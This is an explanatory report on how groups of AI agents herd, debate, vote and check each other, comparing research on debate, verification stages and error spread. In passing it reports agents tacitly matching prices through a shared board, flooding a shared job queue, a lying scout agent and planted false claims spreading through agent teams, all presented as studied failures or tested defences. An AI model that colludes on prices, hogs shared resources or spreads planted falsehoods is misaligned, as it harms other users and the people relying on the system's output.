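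A real group can fit more than one row. In the song experiment, the AI agents' recommendations were more concentrated than people's even when each agent chose alone. On the Gini scale, where 0 means every song has an equal share, the AI populations averaged 0.45 and the humans 0.19. The reasoning models followed each other less, but their independent choices were more concentrated, at 0.53 compared with 0.40 for the other models. Switching to a reasoning model might therefore reduce herding without making the agents' choices more varied. Judges built on one model may share mistakes for a similar reason.

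The tester has to cut off the agents working alone from shared boards and files as well as messages. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, sellers that couldn't communicate directly matched each other's prices to the penny because they could all see a public listings board.

Similar agents cause particular trouble when they share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with background programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. This could have happened without any agent copying another. But the agents still affected each other through the queue, because each agent's requests got in the way of the others', and agents that kept being refused had a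 reason to ask more often. The flood may have resulted from both the agents' similarity and a reinforcing loop.

The agents had no message channels, so cutting channels could not have prevented the flood. Anthropic suggests adding communication instead, through a central forum where agents agree on rules for the shared system, although its success would depend on the agents' prompts and how readily the model collaborates. Removing links makes agents follow each other less, but it may also leave similar agents with no way to avoid a clash, so a designer needs to know what caused the problem before choosing a remedy.

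Letting agents communicate doesn't always stop them from making similar choices and mistakes. When Anthropic told a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that renders images by simulating light. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

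### Two copies in conversation

Two copies of one model are alike, and in a conversation each also responds to the other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its testing of the model, reports a result of this combination. Researchers connected two copies and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of cases, the conversation soon turned to consciousness. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with spiritual language, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript.

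Anthropic called this an attractor state, meaning one that a system moves towards from many starting points, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The drift also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated tests where the model had a specific task or role. When the copies could end a free conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual stage.

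Later measurements show that the theme depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). The figure for Opus 4 is probably lower because conversations were counted differently, by main topic. Copies of Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55 per cent ended in coherent loops instead of emoji or bliss.

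The spiritual ending also occurs in models from companies other than Anthropic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached a spiritual or symbolic phase before the dialogue was half over and stayed in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the dialogues into phases, so it classified some of its own conversations.

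Pairing different models helps to show how much of an agent's drift comes from its partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, both between copies of one model and between different models. They represented the text of each reply as 384 numbers and tracked how those numbers changed. Debates between copies started in a common region and drifted towards an area typical of the model. The same pattern appeared when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them.

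Ko and Geiping's score for how separate these areas are is weaker evidence than it looks. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but the score cannot be less than 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of their eight scores are below 2. The plotted paths and repeated runs are better evidence, and *Worldviews in Large Language Models* also found that each model's endpoints cluster, with some overlap between models.

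When different models debated, they moved towards each other's usual responses, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners while changing relatively little itself, and the partners picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Similarity between the models cannot explain these shifts, because each model is compared with how it ends up responding when it talks to a copy of itself. But the shifts are partly in style, so they do not show that a model would adopt its partner's factual errors.

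A tester could run the same comparison on a writer and a reviewer that use different models, pairing each first with a copy of itself and then with the other. If the reviewer's behavior changes much more than the writer's, the next step is to plant errors in the drafts and see whether the reviewer still objects to them after several rounds.

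## Judging whether debate works as a check

Debate is a popular way to add checking to a deployment without building a separate checker. In the version that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several agents first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. In early results, the groups made fewer factual errors and reasoned better than a single agent.

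A fairer test of whether debating agents check each other compares the debate with a vote among the same agents before they talk. A vote among separate answers can beat a single agent without any discussion, so beating a single agent doesn't show that the agents checked each other. An agent that reads another's answer may find the mistake in it or may copy it, and copying makes the link between them reinforcing.

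### Three agents who talk until they agree

Suppose three agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so a majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

The agents now talk in rounds. In each round, every agent adopts one of the three current answers at random, possibly its own, and they continue until they all agree. On average this copying doesn't change the share of right answers, so a group that starts with two right answers out of three ends up unanimously right two times in three. Overall, the group is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 × 2/3 + 0.288 × 1/3, which is 60 per cent, no better than a single agent.

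If every agent instead switches to the majority's answer after the first round, the group becomes unanimous and is right 64.8 per cent of the time. Each agent is right more often than before, but the group's answer is the same one a vote after the first round would have given.

| How the group decides | 3 agents, each right 60% | 101 agents, each right 60% | 3 agents, each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
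| Votes without talking | 64.8% | about 98% | 35.2% |
| Copies random answers until all agree | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Adopts the first majority's answer | 64.8% | about 98% | 35.2% |

The last column shows that when most agents are wrong, voting makes the group worse than its members. Following the majority has the same effect.

### The martingale theorem

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In its model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent reads all the answers it can see, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

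Let the counts add up to S, with a share p on the right answer. If the agent reads n answers from agents that hold the same belief, about np of them will be right on average, so its expected new share is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, suppose three agents each start with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives each a 60 per cent belief in the right answer. After one round, that belief is 75 per cent if all three answered correctly, 62.5 if two did, 50 if one did and 37.5 if none did. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly 60 per cent. But the accuracy of a majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8 to 64.2 per cent, because all three agents have now seen the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

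The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents in a ring may not, because they see different answers and their beliefs diverge. However, Choi and colleagues found that the result still held approximately in their experiments.

A more important assumption is that agents only count how many others gave each answer. A careful proof has the same weight as a bare assertion, and no agent tests an answer. The theorem therefore describes a debate with only reinforcing links, which pass on right and wrong answers equally well.

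### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues ran debates between five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, voting 76.9 and the best form of debate 73.8. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9. Longer debates usually did worse. With both models, the group did worse than a single agent when a central agent combined the answers in each round. Debate beat voting on some sets, including the medical questions with Qwen, where it scored 80.5 per cent after two rounds, compared with 79.4 for voting.

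The researchers describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The arithmetic results fit the theorem less well. A single Qwen agent scored 81 per cent and a vote among agents scored 99, but a debate in which all the agents read one another's responses scored 67 after three rounds. Losing their independence could have pulled the group's score down towards 81, but not below it, so the discussion probably also led some agents to abandon right answers.

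The researchers also tested two forms of majority-following. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both averaged about 76.3 per cent after two rounds, which recovered most of the loss but didn't beat a plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, the average rose to between 82 and 84 per cent. Real deployments have no answer key, but the result shows how much a debate could gain if agents gave up only wrong answers.

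Voting has its own weakness because agents often make the same mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when the agents' errors are highly correlated. Voting then has to be combined with a way to recognise when a minority has the right answer.

### Recovered minorities and spoiled majorities

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account exactly for the difference between a debate and a vote. A debate gains over a vote when it recovers a correct answer that was outvoted or finds one that nobody had at the start, and it loses when it turns a correct majority wrong.

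For the three agents, the majority is right in 64.8 per cent of cases, a lone agent is right in 28.8 per cent and nobody is right in 6.4 per cent. If the debate never finds an answer that nobody had, it beats the vote only if

0.288 × (recovery rate) > 0.648 × (damage rate)

For debate to produce a net gain, the recovery rate must therefore be more than 2.25 times the damage rate. If debate overturns 10 per cent of correct majorities, it must recover at least 23 per cent of the outvoted correct answers. Random copying recovers a third of the outvoted correct answers but overturns 22 per cent of correct majorities, so it loses 4.8 points.

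In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, groups of four agents debated 300 questions from several academic subjects. At the start, at least one agent had the right answer to 84.0 per cent of the questions, and the majority was right on 72.3 per cent. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3 per cent. The majority's accuracy had risen by four percentage points, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly had fallen by 7.7 points. A checker that reads only the last round can't recover the lost answers, so a designer should keep the first-round answers too.

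The same researchers tested whether agents do more than count answers. They held the candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages an agent received. Some messages gave the reasoning behind a right answer and others gave equally long reasoning behind a wrong one, with the answers removed from both. In all four combinations of model and test set, agents favoured the right answer more after reading the reasoning behind it than after reading the other kind. Agents that only counted answers would have treated both kinds of message alike, so the theorem's central assumption fails for these models, in a direction that helps the right answer.

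Whether that is enough depends on the model and the task. Debates between copies of the small Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently. Ordinary debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 3.2 points more than a vote among 20 samples across eight test sets, but most of that gain came from one set of 60 moral questions. On a set of maths problems, all four groups built on another model, OLMo3-7B, lost accuracy by debating. On 3 to 6 per cent of all the questions, the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, so debate could have raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate is not generally better than voting.

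### Adding a drift towards the truth

Giving confident answers more weight can break the theorem's symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that confident answers are more often right. In the three-agent example, if each right answer adds two counts and each wrong answer adds one, average belief in the right answer rises from 60 to 66.3 per cent in one round. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so the weights are reversed, it falls to 53.5 per cent. Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers trained theirs to report confidence that matched their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to use the scores they received from other agents.

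They also made the starting answers more varied, by sampling ten and keeping the five that included the most distinct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one was right from 79 to 91 per cent, so more debates had a right answer to find. Diversity does not itself add a drift, because agents that only count answers still treat them all alike. It can also weaken a right majority. If eight of ten samples are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the chosen five will include both wrong answers, so the share of right answers falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

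In another reply, *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a private critique to the belief model. Besides counting answers, each agent judges what it has read and adds counts based on that judgement. Its belief in the right answer tends to rise if the critique gives that answer a larger share than its current belief does.

Suppose the three agents receive a critique worth two counts, 1.6 of which go to the right answer. A neutral critique would have given the right answer 1.2, so the advantage is 0.4. Each agent then has ten counts in total, and its expected belief in the right answer rises by 0.4/10, from 60 to 64 per cent. With the same advantage, the next round adds only 2.7 points and the one after that 2, because each new critique is a smaller share of the total. The agents' answers also become more correlated as they read the same material, which makes the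 final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve in early rounds and then decline.

To train the critique, they had a model solve each maths problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions that usually disagreed, and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer. The table shows the difference between debate and voting, in percentage points, before and after the changes in both papers.

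| Study | Model | Ordinary debate minus vote | Modified debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence and diversity | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.6 | +2.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence and diversity | Llama3.1-8B | −1.6 | +2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, trained critique | Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, trained critique | Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, trained critique | Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +4.9 |

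The results of Zhu and colleagues probably overstate how much reporting confidence helps, because they compare trained debaters with a vote among untrained ones. A control group with the same varied starting answers, trained to pick the best answer but not to report confidence, came within 2.0 points of the full method with Qwen and 1.3 with Llama. Liu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between each debate and a vote among the same trained agents. Their gains are uneven, and on one set of 500 maths problems, debate still lowered the trained Qwen3-4B agents' score by 1.1 points.

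### The Bayesian case for debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, are more optimistic about debate than Choi and colleagues. Under their assumptions, the final result of a debate is more likely to be right than the initial majority vote. They assume that each answer reflects an underlying interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept. An agent reads the others' answers as evidence about which interpretation is correct, then answers accordingly.

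Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that at least one first-round answer fits the true interpretation better than any false one, and that the agents' answers are independent evidence once the interpretation is fixed. They accept that copying or shared biases may violate the independence assumption. That assumption seems hard to defend after the first round, when every agent has read the others' answers. Farr and colleagues' simulated search agents reached false consensus by treating repeated evidence as new.

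A good first answer makes the next round better than it would have been without one, but this is true even of agents that only count answers. In the example with five starting counts, belief in the right answer after one round was 50 per cent with one right answer and 37.5 per cent with none. Bad answers can also outweigh a good one. If the good answer makes the true interpretation three times as likely, and two poor answers each make the same false one twice as likely, the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the false interpretation.

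Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories describe different situations. Debate is neutral among similar agents that treat each other equally, and corrective when one agent has a strong right answer that the others can recognise. Their system therefore lets a leader answer alone and consults other agents only if the leader seems unsure, judging by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. On 500 maths problems, the most confident answers by this measure were right 85.5 per cent of the time and the least confident 50.9 per cent.

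With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same problems, the leader alone scored 80.0 per cent, ordinary debate 74.8, a vote among seven answers 86.4 and the new system 87.2. The new system solved only four more problems than the vote, but it used about 1,100 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. The main benefit of choosing when to debate may therefore be lower token use. Relying on confidence also misses the mistakes that a leader makes confidently.

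### Disagreement that changes nothing

Objections in a debate transcript may come from the agents' instructions and so may not show that the agents are checking each other. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions about political and social opinions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the models, agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when told to be friendly and in 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. But in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had chosen before the discussion.

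The questions had no right answers, so keeping an opinion wasn't a mistake, and agents might give up a factual claim more readily. But the experiment shows that the amount of argument is a poor measure of checking. In a checking link, an objection must be able to change the result, so a tester should record each agent's answer before and after every round and, where an answer key exists, count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

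### When the group must trust one agent

Voting can't solve some problems unless the group discusses them first. Psychologists call one kind a hidden profile. For example, four people might be choosing between job candidates A and B. All four know the same three good things about A, and each knows a different good thing about B. Each person sees three points for A and one for B, so a vote before any discussion is unanimous for A. Together they know four points for B, so B is the better choice if the points are equally important.

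*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts this design for language models. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts. Giving all the facts to a single agent tests whether the problem is solvable. The group's accuracy is low before discussion, so the group can succeed only by sharing information.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a hidden profile task, with 400 cases per model about hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the other models' groups were right in 17 to 36 per cent of cases, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so these groups failed at exchanging information rather than at reasoning from it.

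To succeed, an agent must realise that its private fact matters and keep raising it after the others seem to have agreed. The others must then believe that agent over the apparent consensus. Anthropic's test with the lying scout required the opposite, since the listener had to stop believing a source that the others contradicted.

General scepticism therefore helps a group resist lies but makes it more likely to reject true facts that only one agent knows. If a lone dissenter persuades a group 40 per cent of the time, whether right or wrong, an instruction to be more open-minded might raise this to 60 per cent. The group would then accept 20 percentage points more of these true facts, but also 20 points more of the lies. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, recovery and damage would rise together. Debate improves only if the agents get better at telling the two kinds of dissenter apart. This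 is evidently possible, since Mythos 5 was the best of the tested models at both resisting the liar and finding the hidden facts.

Anthropic points out that people don't rely on one general level of trust. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a trader with a record of deception loses business. AI agents mostly lack such institutions and often can't remember who misled them. A designer can still make trust depend on evidence by requiring an agent that disagrees to give the others something they can check. In the report-writing team, an agent that disputes the sales figure of 105,000 could say where the chart is, and the others could open it and read 10,500. Telling the agents to be more sceptical would make them doubt the correction as much as the error.

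## Comparing designs with and without a checking stage

Debating agents can both copy and correct each other, so debates provide little evidence about what a separate checking stage adds. Several research teams have compared complete designs with and without one. Checking usually helped, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure, and the largest reported gap comes from a measure that is easy to misread.

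### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining a design, a model and a benchmark. The six benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The designs were:

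- **Single:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work without any contact, and the system joins their outputs together without a vote.
- **Peer-to-peer:** three agents discuss the task over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Central:** an orchestrator hands out work to three agents, cross-checks what they return and combines it.
- **Hybrid:** the central design, plus some direct messages between the workers.

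All five designs had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues set out to give them equal computing power, with an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, but some of their other figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the peer-to-peer agents could take 27 between them and the central design's workers 45. The central design also had almost the same success rate as the single agent but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The designs whose agents communicate may therefore have had an advantage.

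| Design | Trace-level error amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Peer-to-peer | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 | 44.3 |
| Central | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 | 27.7 |

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

A single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks, so even a design that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The figure of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent.

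Kim and colleagues obtained the factor by analysing tokens in the execution traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did, and they distinguish it from error amplification at the level of whole tasks. They attribute the independent design's factor of 17.2 to individual mistakes that cascade unchecked to the final output, yet that design failed only 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent. They also used one value per design for all six benchmarks, so the factor can't show whether errors spread more on some tasks than on others. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 14.3 to 20.1 for the independent design and 3.8 to 5.0 for the central one.

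The study found much smaller differences in factual errors. The three designs that allow correction (peer-to-peer, central and hybrid) made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where agents can check structured figures fairly easily. Independent agents made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent.

The amplification factors come from the tokens in the traces, while separate validators for each benchmark counted the factual errors. The two results are therefore compatible, but they suggest very different benefits from checking. Independent agents had 3.9 times the central design's amplification factor, but only about 1.35 times as many factual errors as the designs with correction. The count of factual errors is closer to what most designers care about.

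Trace-level amplification was also a poor predictor of success. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for efficiency, overhead and other features of the designs, it had no significant effect, alone or in combination with the number of tools. It mattered only in combination with the single agent's success rate. On tasks where one agent already did well, higher amplification went with lower success.

### Unchecked agents and reinforcing agents

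None of the independent agents sees another's work, so they don't reinforce each other. Comparing 17.2 with 4.4 therefore shows the difference between unchecked work and work that an orchestrator checks, but not whether reinforcing links are worse than checking links.

The peer-to-peer figure matters more for that question, because those agents do read and build on each other's work. Their amplification was 7.8, less than half the 17.2 for agents that never communicate. It should have been higher than 17.2 if the links between peers had mainly spread errors. The peers probably corrected some of each other's mistakes, since a discussion can contain both reinforcing and checking links. Their amplification was still 1.8 times that of the central design, although they completed slightly more tasks, 47.7 per cent compared with 46.3.

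The hybrid design comes closest to a test of adding peer links to a team that already has a checker. Amplification rose from 4.4 to 5.1 and the success rate fell from 46.3 to 45.2 per cent, though the fall is not statistically significant. The types of error changed more. The table gives Kim and colleagues' error rate for each type, with a dash where they don't report one. Numerical drift means a calculated result that ends up more than 5 per cent off, and coordination failures include misread messages and conflicts over who does what.

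| Type of error | Single | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

The orchestrator seems to have been most useful for keeping track of facts that the workers forgot. The hybrid teams, which added peer messages, had more numerical drift than any other design. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors passing between agents. This is the study's best evidence that reinforcing links do harm, but the hybrid teams also took 60 per cent more turns than the central ones, so the extra complexity may have caused some of the errors.

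### Where one agent beat every team

In Minecraft planning and software repair, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent. In planning, the single agent succeeded in 56.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 34.6 for the hybrid design, 33.2 for peer-to-peer, 28.2 for central and 17.0 for independent.

To craft a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item. A central team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used much of its limited budget on messages, and its checking stage had little to correct.

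In software repair, the single agent's success rate was 52.2 per cent and the teams' rates ranged from 44.4 to 51.1. Each configuration had only 20 of these tasks, so any one configuration's rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. In command-line work, also with 20 tasks per configuration, the independent agents roughly matched the single agent, at 35.0 per cent to its 34.4, and the central design did worst, at 27.8.

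In financial analysis, by contrast, all the teams beat the single agent, and the central design raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Its workers could study company filings, news and operations separately before the orchestrator combined the findings. The results thus depended more on how well a task divides into parts than on whether the design had a checker.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, and this finding was the most robust in their statistical tests. The limit isn't strict, since in office tasks the peer-to-peer design succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for a single agent.

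Independent agents, whose work is unchecked, had mixed results on web research with three newer models. They scored lower than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35 per cent compared with 45), but slightly higher with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40 compared with 36) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36 compared with 34). The central design scored higher than the independent one with all three models, at 48, 44 and 48 per cent respectively.

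### Does a reviewer's detection rate explain the gap?

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a simple limit on how much a team can amplify errors. Suppose n agents each do a separate part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the parts, the team fails with probability

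1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is never more than np. Dividing by p, the failure rate of a single agent, gives an amplification of at most n. Now let a central reviewer catch and remove a fraction d of the errors. Each part then keeps an error with probability p(1 − d), so the amplification is at most n(1 − d).

In Banu's example, three coding agents each have a 10 per cent chance of making an error. Without a reviewer, the merged code fails 27.1 per cent of the time, an amplification of 2.71. With a reviewer that catches half the errors, it fails about 14.3 per cent of the time, an amplification of 1.43.

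The model doesn't fit the experiment, although it gives a plausible detection rate. When errors are rare, the unchecked team's amplification is about 1/(1 − d) times the checked team's. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is about 3.9, which would mean that the orchestrator caught about 74 per cent of the errors, as a good reviewer might. But the independent design had three agents, so its amplification could not exceed 3 under the model, and a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. Even the central design's 4.4 is above the limit for three agents with no checking. Errors were also not rare in the experiment, and with a failure rate of 53.4 per cent, three unchecked agents would have an amplification of only 1.68.

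Banu warns against treating the two published factors as estimates of n or d, and uses them only to support the claim that unchecked teams amplify errors more. The 74 per cent is therefore not a measured detection rate. Another result from Kim and colleagues also casts doubt on whether the orchestrator's skill at catching errors explains the gap. When they mixed strong and weak models in central teams for web research, weak orchestrators with strong workers beat strong orchestrators with weak workers by 2 to 5 percentage points for all three companies' models. The quality of the workers' output seems to have mattered at least as much as that of the check.

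The formula is still useful for planning. It implies that a team of n agents is no more likely to fail than one of its members if the reviewer catches at least 1 − 1/n of the errors. That is two thirds for three agents and 90 per cent for ten, so a designer who adds workers needs a better reviewer to keep the same level of safety. The real requirement may be higher, because the formula assumes that the reviewer never spoils correct work. The formula also leaves out links between the workers, so it cannot be used to compare checking with reinforcing.

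### Teams with one faulty member

The scaling study compares how well designs perform, but it doesn't test whether they recover from disturbances. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, came closer to a stability test by making one agent faulty and measuring how much worse the team did. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences. They tested six existing systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on coding, maths, translation and judging texts.

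Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer and so can notice when one is wrong.

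Both linear systems ended with an agent that tested the code, yet they were affected most. Messages travelled in only one direction, so the tester could not send faulty code back to the coder. The LangChain reviewer in Xie and colleagues' experiment had the same problem.

The differences between the three structures may be partly due to the choice of tasks. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems ran only on coding, while both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks. Faults did the most damage in coding, where performance across all the systems fell by 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in translation.

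Adding checks to an existing team is a cleaner test, because the rest of the design stays the same. Huang and colleagues added the "Challenger", an instruction to every agent to question the messages it receives, and the "Inspector", an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages in transit. In the best case, the two together recovered 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat. The models are old, but the result shows that a team without a hierarchy can also recover from a faulty member.

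Repeating the test with a different type of fault could give different results. Code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt performance more than code with syntax errors. Corrupting more of an agent's messages did more harm than putting more errors into each message. In a few cases, the corrupted messages improved results, by as much as 12.1 per cent for a debate system that judged texts. Perhaps an obvious mistake gave the other debater something useful to argue against.

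### Catching an error without stopping it

A reviewer can spot a false claim and still leave it in circulation. Xie and colleagues built a claim-tracing layer to prevent this, and it lowered the transmission rate in their infection model. The layer intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradicted claim and lets the work continue.

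The three operating modes differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode passes them on with a warning. The balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as summarisers and decision-makers, and the strict mode verifies all of them. The table compares these modes with three other defences. "Usable and clean" means that the team finished the task and the result did not contain the planted claim.

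| Defence | Claim kept out of the result | Usable and clean | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tracing, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

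Using AGrail or controlling the agents' turns kept most false claims out of the results but rarely let the team finish its work, so counting only false claims would have made both methods look far better than they were.

The figures for claim tracing also slightly overstate how well it works, because they include false claims that Xie and colleagues stated bluntly, which usually failed even without a defence. For claims presented as company policy or urgent security fixes, the averages are 86, 90 and 93 per cent. On LangGraph, one of the three software kits in this test, all three modes kept out only 77 per cent of the claims about security. The layer also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so it may work less well where no such reference exists.

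The most useful result for a designer comes from removing parts of the layer: detection alone achieved almost nothing. Without any layer, the false claim stayed out of the result in 2.2 per cent of runs. When the layer could detect false claims but not block or return them, the figure was 3.1 per cent, and this version used almost five times as many tokens. Similarly, d in Banu's formula can include only the errors that the reviewer actually removes.

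### How many failures come from weak verification

Experiments with planted faults show what a check can do, but not how often multi-agent systems fail for lack of one. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 traces from seven open-source systems and sorted the naturally occurring failures into 14 types.

Verification problems accounted for 21.3 per cent of the failures identified in the paper, compared with 41.8 per cent for problems in how people specified the system and its roles, and 36.9 per cent for poor coordination between agents. The verification category includes stopping too early. Excluding those cases, missing, incomplete or incorrect checks made up about 14 per cent of all failures. A diagram elsewhere in the paper shows 31.4 per cent for the whole category, apparently from an earlier round of labelling, so the exact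 share deserves little weight.

Even a reliable share would not show how many failures a good checker could prevent. Such a checker might catch problems that began elsewhere, such as a program that ignores part of its instructions. But some of the failing systems already had checkers. ChatDev, which simulates a software company with its own quality-assurance phase, produced correct programs for only a third of its tasks. Cemri and colleagues changed its roles and structure, which improved its results by at most 15.6 per cent, and concluded that simple fixes were not enough.

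### A swarm that searched for bugs

Agents can also influence each other without a visible loss of performance. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it ran separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents sharing a forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

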